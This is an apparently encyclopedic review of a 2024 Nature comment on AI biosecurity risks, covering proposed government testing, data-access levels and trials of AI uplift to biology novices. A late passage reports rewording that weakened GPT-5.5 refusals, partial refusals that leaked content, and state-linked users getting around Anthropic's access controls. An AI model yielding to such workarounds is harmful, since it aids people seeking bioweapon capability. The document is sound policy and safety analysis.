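# "AI could pose pandemic-scale biosecurity risks": the 2024 Nature comment, its proposals and their reception

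## What the comment argues and why it turns to governments

*AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* is a comment article, published in *Nature* on 21 November 2024 (volume 635, pages 808–811), about the danger that artificial intelligence could help someone, by accident or on purpose, to create a pathogen able to start a pandemic. Jaspreet Pannu, Sarah Gebauer, Greg McKelvey, Anita Cicero and Tom Inglesby wrote it. Gebauer and McKelvey worked at RAND, a non-profit think tank in California, and the other three worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in Baltimore, which Inglesby directs. Scientists from every field read *Nature*, but the authors' main request is for governments to decide which biological risks from AI matter most and what testing and safeguards those risks call for.

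This account of the comment relies on its opening paragraphs, which RAND reproduces in its publication record, and on the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024). That response, submitted to the US AI Safety Institute in December, cites the comment for five worrying capabilities. Any other proposal is attributed to the companion paper or submission that states it.

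### Two kinds of model, and two ways to cause harm

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are AI models trained mainly on text. Biological AI models are ones that learn from large amounts of biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, or can manipulate such data in a meaningful way. One example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

The worry about large language models is that they can bring existing knowledge to many more people. Biological AI models might produce information that nobody had before and so, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security puts it, raise the ceiling on the harm that misuse could do. The two kinds are starting to work together. In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, a preprint that came out five months before the comment, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues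 (2024) pointed to early signs that language models can help people operate biological AI models, which would in time put powerful tools within reach of less experienced researchers.

Large companies build most of the major language models, which number in the dozens. But there are hundreds, possibly thousands, of biological AI models, and many come from university groups with little money and little awareness of biosecurity. A small specialised model could also have a more worrying ability than the biggest ones.

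Late in 2024, Inglesby gave The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, an example of how an accident could happen. In this example, a model designs the next pandemic virus, one for which no vaccine exists, and everyone agrees that nobody should make it. A scientist makes it anyway, to see whether it is as dangerous as predicted. For deliberate misuse, Inglesby thought mainly of trained scientists in a state's secret weapons programme.

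In the preprint, Pannu and colleagues argue that tests should treat accident and misuse alike and assess whether a model makes large-scale harm to the public more likely, whatever anyone intends. They therefore object to the question used in early studies, whether a chatbot helps people plan a biological attack, because it is vague, leaves too much out, and makes little sense for a model that does not work in words. They also want testers to put pandemic-scale risk, the risk of harm from a transmissible agent that could spread widely, ahead of the risk of local harm. Their reasons are that nobody could test for every possible misuse and that there may be little chance to stop such an agent once it is spreading.

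### The case for government action

The comment opens by describing tests at Los Alamos National Laboratory that measure how well OpenAI's GPT-4o helps people with routine laboratory tasks. Pannu and colleagues count these tests among only a handful of efforts to address the biological risks of AI since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and they want much more to be done.

The comment argues that AI-assisted biology holds real promise for human health but is unpredictable and could pose significant risks, and that few tests for those risks exist. Governments should therefore move faster to decide which risks deserve most attention and what would count as adequate testing and mitigation, drawing on the decades of experience that officials and scientists have in reducing pandemic-scale risks from biological research.

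There is no real dispute about the benefits. Inglesby guessed in the interview that 98% or 99% of AI's effect on the life sciences will be good if society gets it right.

The claim that few tests existed had solid support at the time. In the preprint, Pannu and colleagues list what twelve leading AI companies had made public by March 2024 about their evaluations for biological risk, which test models for abilities that could cause harm. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a detailed approach. Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft said they ran some kind of check but gave little or no detail, and the other six had published nothing. Two small experiments had compared people planning an attack with a chatbot's help to people who had only a search engine, and neither found a statistically significant difference. Both experiments covered only language models, and no outside party had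 published a biosecurity assessment of any biological AI model.

Companies and universities build the models, but one reason for governments to fill the gap is that a test result means little until someone decides what result is unacceptable. A company can set that threshold for itself, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done, but the preprint's authors found no shared view of how much concern a given level of ability should cause. Inglesby thought that companies were willing to test but lacked a clear statement of which harms to look for. Some months later, a policy brief from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) made the same complaint, saying that AI companies and many governments had warned of biological threats but no government had said which risks were most important to test for.

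The other reason is that scientists and officials have decades of experience with dual-use research, which is meant to be beneficial but could be misused to cause harm. They have worked out which experiments deserve special review, and the more recent US guidance depends more on what an experiment could do to a pathogen than on which pathogen it uses. Pannu and colleagues want people who test AI models to start from that work.

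The argument does not assume that the danger had already arrived. Inglesby told The Cipher Brief that neither kind of model yet appeared able to design the things that worried him most, but that rapid progress made it very hard to say when that would change. An untrained terrorist with a chatbot was not his main concern, since making a pathogen still took laboratory skill. *AI Could One Day Engineer a Pandemic, Experts Warn* (Pillay, 2024) quotes Cicero as saying that without proper oversight the risks could appear "within the next 20 years, and maybe even much less". Both views are informed guesses, given without a calculation.

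### From voluntary pledges to binding rules

The *Nature* comment opens with a call for governments to clarify risks and define adequate tests. Three months earlier, Pannu, Cicero and Inglesby had made a more demanding proposal in *AI and biosecurity*, an August 2024 *Science* article written with Bloomfield and colleagues, which asked national governments to pass laws. Under their plan for the United States, a federal agency could put a narrow class of advanced biological AI models through an independent safety evaluation before release, and impose safety measures where the results called for them. Whether a model fell into that class would depend on the computing power and the sensitivity of the data behind it. Both companies and universities would have to comply, with or without federal money, and officials would start from a presumption in favour of openness.

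The obvious alternative to a law was to rely on the voluntary commitments that developers had just made in Responsible AI x Biodesign. This statement of values and commitments grew out of an October 2023 meeting at the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design. According to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*, more than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries joined at first, and 175 had joined by late August 2024. Signatories promised to evaluate their models for dangerous abilities before release, to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, and to keep their research open, limiting access only where an AI system posed an identified and unresolved risk. Cicero and Inglesby signed as supporters.

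Bloomfield and colleagues call these commitments important but want more. They say that academics are under pressure to publish quickly and that people who build models usually lack biosecurity expertise. They also say there is no standard way to evaluate the risk, so two groups could both keep the promise and do very different things. The preprint adds that the signatories promised to test for dangerous capabilities without defining those capabilities.

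The case of a model called Evo shows how little one group's caution can achieve. Its developers excluded from the training data all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the broad group of organisms that includes animals and plants. They then published the model's weights, the numbers that define how it operates, as is normal in academia. Within weeks, other scientists got around this precaution by refining the model with data on viruses that infect humans, though these viruses belonged to a harmless family. Three of the people who wrote the *Science* article had helped to create Evo.

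The article also argues from precedent. Society does not rely on scientists' goodwill alone to protect participants in experiments or to make sure that laboratories handle live Ebola virus safely. US rules govern federally funded research on human subjects, and the federal government also oversees dual-use research, a tiny fraction of the life sciences. The Food and Drug Administration holds human trials of new medicines to ethical standards even when a private company funds them.

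These examples show that science can flourish under formal review, but they fit AI models less well. A board reviewing a drug trial looks at a procedure that the researchers have described in advance, whereas someone reviewing a biological AI model first has to find out what it can do, using tests that mostly did not exist in 2024. Also, the nearest precedent, the US policy on dual-use research, was compulsory only for people with federal funding. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security acknowledges in its submission that such a policy would have to cover private developers too to work for AI.

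Some experts thought that any rules would be premature. In Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, argued that making such weapons is very complicated and that regulators need to understand what the models can do before regulating them. Bloomfield and colleagues concede part of this, since they did not expect the models of 2024 to pose substantial risks. But they argue that scientists can already produce good data on what makes pathogens dangerous, will soon produce more of it at lower cost, and could then train models that go beyond anything in nature. The objection also seems too broad to me, because compulsory testing is one way regulators would learn what the models can do. It is stronger against restrictions on access, and against the cost and delay that compulsory tests would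 bring to small laboratories.

### Control at the point where designs become DNA

A different objection accepts the risk but disputes where to put the controls. The scientists most closely linked with it are David Baker, who directs the Institute for Protein Design and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and George Church, a geneticist at Harvard. Both also signed the Responsible AI x Biodesign statement. A protein design is only a computer file until someone makes the DNA that encodes it, and most researchers buy their DNA from specialist suppliers. Synthesis screening, in which makers of synthetic DNA and RNA check orders and customers, would catch a dangerous design whatever software had produced it, without restricting the design tools themselves. In an interview quoted in OODA Loop's *Dozens of Top Scientists Sign Effort to Prevent A.I. Bioweapons*, Baker said DNA synthesis "is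 the appropriate place to regulate".

Other protein designers took a similar position after the comment appeared. In a submission, members of Rosetta Commons (2025), a community of protein-modelling researchers, made screening the priority and criticised the lack of empirical evidence about the risks of purely computational research.

Bloomfield and colleagues cite Baker and Church for the view that control at this point will be enough, because digital information is harmless by itself. Baker and Church (2024) take a milder position in *Protein design meets biosecurity*, a one-page editorial in *Science*. They say that screening alone may not suffice, because screeners look for similarity to known pathogens and a newly designed protein may resemble nothing in nature. They therefore want suppliers to log every sequence they make, and investigators to search the logs only in an emergency. They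 reason that biology is so complex that nobody is likely to create a dangerous agent at the first attempt, so a search of the logs could trace a threat to its source while it was still emerging. They do resist AI regulation strict enough to slow protein design.

The *Science* article's reply is that screening is necessary but insufficient. In August 2024 no country required it by law, and a new White House directive covered only recipients of federal funds. Even with a law in place, skilled people could make genetic material without going through a supplier. Pannu and colleagues add in the preprint that once a dangerous design is public, it is a blueprint for any person, group or country that ignores the screening rules.

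The lack of a law is a weak argument for reviewing models, since passing a law would fix it. The other two points are stronger, and they apply most to the actor Inglesby feared most, a state with its own laboratories. But such a state might also train its own models, which an American review would not cover. How much that matters depends on where the best models come from. Bloomfield and colleagues examined 59 publications on biological AI models and found that 58% had a US author and 14% had a Chinese author. Of the 20 models that had used the most computing power, 18 involved someone in the United States. On those figures, an American rule would have covered most, but not all, of the leading models in 2024.

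Logging can help identify who made an agent, but if the agent spreads from person to person, the answer may come after an outbreak has begun. Baker and Church's reliance on logging is therefore justified only if someone notices failed attempts before an outbreak begins.

Later work gave each side some support. A team led by Microsoft showed in 2025 that toxic proteins redesigned with AI could evade screening, and the same project led to better screening. There is now little disagreement about the need for a law. Baker and Inglesby both signed *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter that the Foundation for American Innovation helped to organise, which asks Congress to make both screening and record-keeping compulsory. The letter takes no position on whether anyone should review models before release. Pannu has continued to argue for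 several layers of defence, and in The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards* proposes restricting the most dangerous biological data before models can learn from it.

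## How the proposed testing would work

In the *Nature* comment, Pannu and colleagues leave governments to decide what counts as adequate testing. Members of the same group describe a possible approach in three companion documents: the *Science* article of August 2024, the submission of December 2024, and *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025), the *PLOS Computational Biology* version of their preprint. In the combined process, reviewers choose a model, decide which abilities to look for, test for them, compare the result with a preset limit, and apply a safeguard if the model has crossed it.

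### Which models to review

Most biological AI models would not go through this process. In its submission, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security recommends scrutinizing a model if its developers claim it has a capability of concern (one that could help cause serious biological harm), if it was trained on highly sensitive biological data, or if its training took more than 10²³ calculations. Assessors could first judge the model without running it, then test it if that assessment raised concerns.

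Relying on developers' claims makes some sense, because the worrying ability is often also useful. A model that predicts which virus variants will escape today's vaccines could help people design better ones, and its developers will want to say so. But a developer who wanted to avoid review could claim less. The condition on data is harder to avoid if someone can check it, and the submission calls for the US AI Safety Institute to develop tools that detect sensitive data in a training set. Data would count as highly sensitive only if it concerned a worrying property, such as how a pathogen spreads or evades immunity, and the pathogen could cause a pandemic or be modified so that it might.

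The group has used two different numbers for the condition on computing power. In the *Science* article, Bloomfield and colleagues gave 10²⁶ operations as an example of a threshold, which is 1,000 times the 10²³ in the submission. (An operation is a single calculation, and the count covers all of a model's training.) Both numbers come from the executive order on AI that the White House issued in October 2023, which applied 10²⁶ to AI models in general and 10²³ to models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025.

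The Center put the frontier for biological AI models at about 10²³ in late 2024, so the higher threshold would have covered few of them, if any. The article partly addressed this with a lower, unspecified threshold for models trained on especially sensitive data that is not widely available. The submission warns against relying on computing power alone, since a small model can acquire a capability of concern from the right data. It also says the threshold will probably need regular revision as training becomes more efficient.

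### Capabilities instead of a list of pathogens

Once reviewers have chosen a model, Pannu and colleagues want testers to ask whether it can produce a dangerous property, such as greater transmissibility, in any pathogen. In the *PLOS* paper, they argue against instead testing what the model can do with each pathogen on an official list. Modern biotechnology can move a trait from one organism to another, so a dangerous design need not belong to any listed species, and a list may make people less watchful for whatever it omits. They say lists remain useful for controlling access to whole organisms, for instance through export controls.

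This approach is less clear than a list. "AI could pose pandemic-scale biosecurity risks" acknowledges that a list shows developers exactly where the line is. People can argue for a long time about what counts as an ability to increase transmissibility.

Like the preprint, the *PLOS* paper prioritises pandemic-scale risks to people, animals or plants. Pannu and colleagues acknowledge that this departs from ordinary biosafety, which focuses more on common but less serious accidents. They add that harm from a toxin or a non-transmissible pathogen is self-limiting, whereas a pandemic can force governments to adopt containment measures that cause further harm.

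The submission lists five capabilities that experts agreed were particularly concerning, in a footnote that cites the *Nature* comment and the preprint. In broad terms, they are:

- designing viruses that evade immunity
- designing traits that help a pathogen spread
- turning animal pathogens into human ones
- making a pathogen harm some human populations selectively
- modelling how a disease spreads from the pathogen's genome

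Elsewhere the submission cites the comment for another example, producing large amounts of data on how easily viruses spread, so the five are not a complete list.

The proposed tests closely follow US policy on dual-use research. A May 2024 White House policy lists experimental outcomes that call for a risk assessment, and the *PLOS* paper pairs each outcome with things an AI model might do. Nine outcomes fall in the policy's Category 1, which covers dual-use research of concern. The paper proposes that testers start with the four in Category 2, which covers pathogens with pandemic potential.

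In the comment's table, all five capabilities have a counterpart in Category 1, but only immune evasion and transmissibility also appear in Category 2. Turning an animal pathogen into a human one is missing from Category 2, although many pandemics have begun with a virus crossing from animals to people. The old categories may therefore be more useful for choosing which capabilities to test than for deciding which to test first.

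The authors counted only one AI capability in the table, designing virus variants that evade immunity, as fully achieved and scientifically validated by May 2025.

### Testing without creating the hazard

Testers often score large language models on their answers to a set of questions. Most biological AI models cannot be tested this way because they take in and produce sequences or molecular structures instead of sentences, so testers have to give them a computational task and score the output. Uplift trials, which measure how much better people do with a model than with other tools, are also poorly suited to biological models, because the main worry is that these models could produce new knowledge.

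Scoring the output is difficult. If a model proposes a change to a virus, evaluators may not be able to tell from the sequence alone whether the change would work. They could make the virus to find out, at the risk of an accident. They could also write a program that predicts how dangerous a sequence is, but other people could then use it to make sequences more dangerous. Even before the output is scored, the test may have produced a harmful design that nobody had before. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security adds that other countries could mistake a government's tests for work on offensive weapons.

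The group proposes using proxy tasks, which are harmless tasks that stand in for dangerous ones. The submission suggests testing whether a model's designs make a harmless microbe more transmissible. The *Science* article suggests testing whether AI-run robots can build a benign pathogen without human help.

Proxy tasks make testing safer, but it is unclear how much success with a harmless microbe reveals about a dangerous one. A model might do well only because scientists have studied the harmless microbe so thoroughly. A proxy that more closely resembles the real task gives more informative results, but those results would also be more useful to someone planning harm. The submission therefore recommends that testers keep detailed results private and share them through a secure platform. Because this makes independent criticism harder, the submission also proposes giving some experts outside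 government secure access to the full details.

Cost is another obstacle for small university groups. In its submission, the Center says it wants the government or an outside provider to offer a ready-made set of tests, and suggests that research grants include money to use them. The Center also warns that testing one model at a time can miss a capability that appears only when someone combines several models or connects one to an automated laboratory. Testing every combination would be impossible, so the Center asks for research into which ones matter.

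### The ESM3 comparison

For some capabilities, testers can use laboratory results that already exist. The submission's main example is ESM3, a large model that works with the sequence, structure and function of proteins. Its developers compared two versions, one trained without sequences related to potentially concerning viral proteins and one trained with them. (Their filter drew partly on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, so a list still did some of the work.)

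Both versions of the model had to predict how mutations would affect viral proteins, without being trained specifically for that task. The correct answers came from experiments that measured how well many mutants of a protein worked. ProteinGym, a benchmark that developers normally use to measure a model's general performance, combines 217 such datasets. The version trained without the viral data did worse on viral proteins, with no undue loss of performance on other proteins.

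A benchmark built for another purpose can serve as a safety test, cheaply and without anyone making a dangerous virus. The comparison also tested data filtering as a safeguard, because the developers had filtered the data for only one of the two versions. The developers of Evo 2, a later model trained on genomes, adapted the same benchmark for their biosecurity evaluation. The submission recommends such tests for all models that can generate biological sequences or structures.

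The result does not establish that either version of ESM3 was dangerous, or that the filtered one was safe. Predicting how a mutation affects a single protein is far simpler than designing a virus that spreads, and a lower score does not show whether the remaining ability is low enough. Other models may also respond differently. The submission cites a study of OpenFold, a model that predicts protein shapes. Removing broad categories of shape from its training data made little difference to how well it handled them. Some models can evidently compensate for missing data, so developers would need to check the effect of each exclusion.

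### Thresholds and safeguards

Both the *Science* article and the *PLOS* paper propose setting the threshold for a worrying result before the test, which would make it harder for a developer to explain away a bad score. In the robot example, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest the threshold could be the percentage of steps that AI has fully automated.

Pannu and colleagues also describe thresholds that companies had set for language models. Anthropic's appeared to be a 25% gain in accuracy on questions relevant to biological weapons, compared with using Google alone, but the company had not disclosed the exact questions. Neither paper offers a number for a biological AI model. RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* summarises a workshop whose participants favoured "if–then" thresholds tied to measurable indicators, so that officials could act in time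 even when nobody can calculate the full risk. The level of such a threshold would still depend on how much risk a government will accept in return for the benefits.

The submission proposes several safeguards for models that cross the threshold. One is to leave sensitive data out of the training set. This is relatively simple, but developers have to do it before training, when they have no test results yet. Other people can also undo this precaution once a model's weights are public, as happened with Evo.

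The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security recommends restricting access to models with a capability of concern. Users would work with the model through a controlled interface, after screening that could range from simple registration to strict identity checks. The host could watch for misuse and tighten the rules later. Chatbots often refuse dangerous requests, but the Center knew of no biological AI model that did so. A model that checked its own designs would need a large collection of dangerous sequences for comparison and a way to predict the risk of new ones, and both could be misused.

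Developers could also decide not to release a model, or not to build it. The submission outlines a review before development, in which a university committee and the funding agency would weigh the likely risks and benefits, as they do for some laboratory experiments. This was one suggestion among many in 2024, but it has since become a much larger part of the group's work.

### Moving the controls upstream

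In *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Pannu, Cicero and Inglesby, explain why safeguards added after training are not enough. They cite an analysis of more than 1,100 biological AI models in which fewer than 1.5% had any safeguard against misuse. Many developers also publish their models' weights, and nobody can add a safeguard to copies that others have already downloaded.

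One response is to control the data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) and *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) propose sorting data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what a model could learn from it.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below; this covers the vast majority of biological data | No restrictions |
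| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of use |
| 2 | Worrying traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity |
| 3 | Worrying traits of viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use |
| 4 | Traits that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than their known natural forms | Screening in advance |

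At the top two levels, researchers would send their code to a secure computing environment that holds the data, and only checked results would leave. Health researchers already study patient records this way, though they don't use the method for large AI training runs.

Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework, but they had endorsed a broader appeal for data controls that followed a 2025 conference at Asilomar in California. The five levels came out of that appeal.

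An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules for all US scientists, whoever paid for the research. The rules would cover only new data, and governments would lift them for a pathogen that was causing a major outbreak. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting it. They would be guaranteed an official decision by a set deadline and could appeal it.

This proposal addresses the weakness of data exclusion. Releasing an open model is less worrying if people cannot get the data they need to retrain it, and Bloomfield and colleagues think that data controls could lead to more open models. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) predicts that AI tools for biology will continue to need large datasets, which supports controlling data.

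A rule for new data cannot restrict viral sequences that are already public. The proposal therefore depends on the assumption that the most dangerous AI abilities require scarcer measurements of how a virus behaves, such as how well it spreads. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. They say the levels will need revision if models can generalise well enough from sequences.

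Controls on data can also work alongside controls on models. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, compares the data levels with a plan by Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello of NTI, a non-profit security organisation. Under the NTI plan, access to a biological AI tool would depend on how risky the tool is.

The other response is to review models before they are trained. Hanke and colleagues would require a review if developers can reasonably expect a model to have a capability of concern, or if they plan to train it on data from levels 1 to 4. Their proposal replaces the first two conditions in the 2024 submission with these and drops the threshold for computing power. Dropping it is consistent with the point, made in seminar slides published by ACHS (2026), a health-security centre in Asia, that many biological tools need only modest computing power.

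An early review is more practical for biological AI models than for chatbots because many biological models have a single purpose that their developers know from the start. It suits large general-purpose models less well. If developers left the viral data out of such a model's training and foresaw no dangerous ability, the model would meet neither condition, though the old computing threshold might have covered it.

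Reviewers would score a model's risks and benefits separately, then weigh them together. The risk score would be higher if the model was likely to work across many pathogens, outperform existing public models, or have open weights. For a high benefit score, developers would have to show a clear near-term public health use, and reviewers would ask whether a less risky method could achieve the same thing.

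Testing would still happen after training, but it would follow a plan agreed beforehand. For example, developers might promise to restrict access if tests showed that the model could predict successful variants of viruses outside its training data. As a last resort, reviewers could recommend that nobody build the model.

The *Science* article had called for compulsory evaluation before release. Hanke and colleagues want their reviews to begin voluntarily and, once the process has proved useful, to become compulsory for models that could pose pandemic-scale risks. At universities, the scientist leading a project would flag it for review, and Hanke and colleagues concede that some might not do so in order to protect their funding. They also expect reviews to cover only a small share of models, which may be optimistic because level 1 includes sequence data from any virus that infects animals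 or plants, however harmless.

Consistency may be the hardest problem. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise US dual-use policy for asking scientists what they "reasonably anticipated" from an experiment, a standard that people apply differently. Yet their own definitions of levels 1 to 4 use the same phrase, and the upstream review depends on what developers can reasonably expect. They propose that the Pathogen Data Board turn the definitions into objective rules that name virus families, types of data and quantities. Those rules would be easier to follow but would bring back some of the rigidity that led the group to reject lists of pathogens.

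## What studies since 2024 show about the risk

### The Los Alamos pilot

The comment opens with the Los Alamos tests, whose results came out only in December 2025, after the experiment had changed. When OpenAI (2024) announced the project, it planned to study how GPT-4o helped experts and novices with standard laboratory tasks. Users could talk to the model and show it their equipment through a camera. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a pilot study with ten novices. Five used the internet and ChatGPT o1, a reasoning model that they questioned by typing, and the other five had only the internet.

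The team had started with a voice-and-video version of ChatGPT, but volunteers found it distracting, and its instructions often mentioned a red button that the equipment did not have. The published study is therefore a successor to the one described in the comment.

The participants, all Los Alamos employees, had to make harmless *E. coli* bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. The work took three days, and each person could try twice. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five with internet access but no ChatGPT. After the second attempt, four people with ChatGPT and three without it had finished. Laboratory analysis confirmed proinsulin in samples from three people in the ChatGPT group and two in the other group.

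A final difference of one person could easily be chance. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so the results do not show what novices could do alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the results consistent with uplift but say measuring it would take more participants. They also found the task too easy for measuring uplift, since most people without AI managed it. The most useful finding may be that bad advice about specific machines caused the early volunteers a lot of confusion. The team therefore suggests that developers could limit misuse by having models refuse to explain how to operate common laboratory equipment.

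### Is laboratory skill a barrier?

Less than two weeks after the comment appeared, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) made the sceptical case. It covered the four studies its authors had found of whether language models help people plan a biological attack. One did not compare the models with internet search, and two were the inconclusive experiments that Pannu and colleagues had already cited. In the fourth, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" but did not publish enough detail for others to judge it.

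Peppin and colleagues objected more broadly that planning is only an early step. An attacker also needs materials, a laboratory, practical skill and a way to release the agent, and they knew of no experiment on how better information affects those later steps. They were also doubtful about biological AI models, because even AlphaFold's predictions worked less well in drug design than experimentally determined structures, and the data needed to train more capable models was scarce and expensive.

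Peppin and colleagues conclude that biological harm from AI is "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", and add that dismissing it would be irresponsible. Pannu and colleagues did not claim an immediate threat either, and both groups want more attention on biological AI models. They differ over what to do while the evidence is poor. Peppin and colleagues oppose compulsory tests that lack a sound method, whereas Pannu and colleagues want governments to get sound methods developed quickly. The early studies cannot settle the matter, since a small experiment that finds no significant effect may have missed one.

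In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that language models already raise the risk. This goes further than the comment, which McKelvey co-wrote. They think safety assessments overstate the barrier posed by tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. As evidence, they cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also questioned three models from 2024 and judged that all three gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus.

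This shows that the models could put much of the necessary knowledge into words, but not that a novice could act on it. The evidence comes from conversations with the models, and making explosives is a different skill from growing viruses.

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at the biosecurity research organisation SecureBio, defend a similar position from their own experience. They say that people can learn basic techniques in weeks but need years of experience to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They think the simplest routes to harm need only the basic techniques. As evidence that these are accessible, they note that US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year enter a competition to engineer organisms.

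Most of those students had teachers and a working laboratory, which a lone attacker might not have. The argument is also more relevant to the total risk than to AI's share of it. If basic skills are easy to learn without AI, AI adds little at that stage, and its main contribution would have to be the expert judgement that takes people years to acquire.

### Larger trials with language models

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested novices on a much larger scale. Their organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with safer materials. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual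 safety filters. Nobody taught the participants any techniques or told them which materials to use.

Very few people in either group completed the three core tasks: 4 of 77 in the language-model group (5.2%) and 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). On other measures, the models seemed to help a little. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the language-model group succeeded, against 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The language-model group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

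After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that a language model makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that the models made success less likely. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site says the trial gives "some confidence" that there was no large effect.

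Hong and colleagues planned their trial for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but there were so few successes that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

Some of the failures had nothing to do with manual skill, although the low success rate looks like evidence that tacit knowledge is important, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) presents an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' chats and notebooks. The analysis focuses on a task that began at the computer, where participants had to choose which pieces of DNA to join.

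The original analysis counted 56 people in the language-model group as choosing correctly, but many of them had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones, often after bad advice from a model. Only 29 used the right pieces and a suitable method, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore be as high as 41%, compared with 21% on the original count. The 29 may have been unusually able, so the others might not have done as well even with good advice. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better, so a new trial could find more uplift.

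Language models helped novices far more with work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to language models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper's figure of 4.16 times more accurate is a ratio of odds. Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI.

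The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the participants were not getting the most out of them. In one exercise the models did not help, perhaps because everyone received the key scientific paper at the start. If so, some of the uplift in other exercises may have come from help with finding the right information.

About 90% of the participants with language models, which dated from 2025, gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. In April 2026, SecureBio assessed two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release and found that they usually recognised risky requests and kept their answers general. However, rewording a request sometimes weakened a refusal, and some answers that began with a refusal went on to supply part of the solution. SecureBio did not test how well the safeguards would withstand a determined attempt to break them, and OpenAI had switched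 off a separate content filter for the assessment.

GPT-5.5 outscored essentially every human expert who had taken SecureBio's tests of biological knowledge. SecureBio concluded that novices would probably gain less from the model because its answers were general, but that it might still help experts plan sophisticated work.

None of the novice trials represent Inglesby's main concern, trained scientists in a state weapons programme. There is a little evidence about such users. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic disrupted five possible attempts, between December 2025 and August 2026, to use its models in ways that could support biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that enhance dangerous viruses. Anthropic concluded that people linked to hostile states were doing significant dual-use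 research and routinely getting around its access controls, but it did not take the cases as a sign that an attack was imminent. The users' intentions remain unclear, because the same experiments can have legitimate aims.

### Biological AI models

Researchers have studied biological AI models much less, and the most striking new evidence is about what the models can design. IBTimes UK's *AI Creates 16 Brand-New Viral Genomes Never Seen in Nature* (2026) describes a study, published in *Science* in August 2026, in which scientists used generative AI to design 16 complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. Such viruses could help treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. According to Bettelheim and Owens, the study was the first to use the technology to create an organism not found in nature.

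Designing a whole genome is much harder than the task in the ESM3 comparison. Hanke and colleagues note that the work raised concerns about people using similar methods on small viruses that could cause a pandemic. But the result comes from a proxy task and does not show that those methods would work on a virus that infects humans.

Other laboratory results are more reassuring. Hanke and colleagues report that when researchers tested AI-redesigned proteins of the kind that synthesis screening had missed, the proteins were not active enough to work properly. They also say that most existing biological AI models pose no substantial risk. The concern is therefore about a small number of models, as it was in the 2024 comment, but no trial has yet measured how much those models would help someone cause harm.

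### What experts forecast

With no direct way to measure the chance of a pandemic, researchers have asked experts to estimate it. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 forecasters with strong track records estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median answers depended on what they were asked to assume:

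| Assumption | Median expert estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
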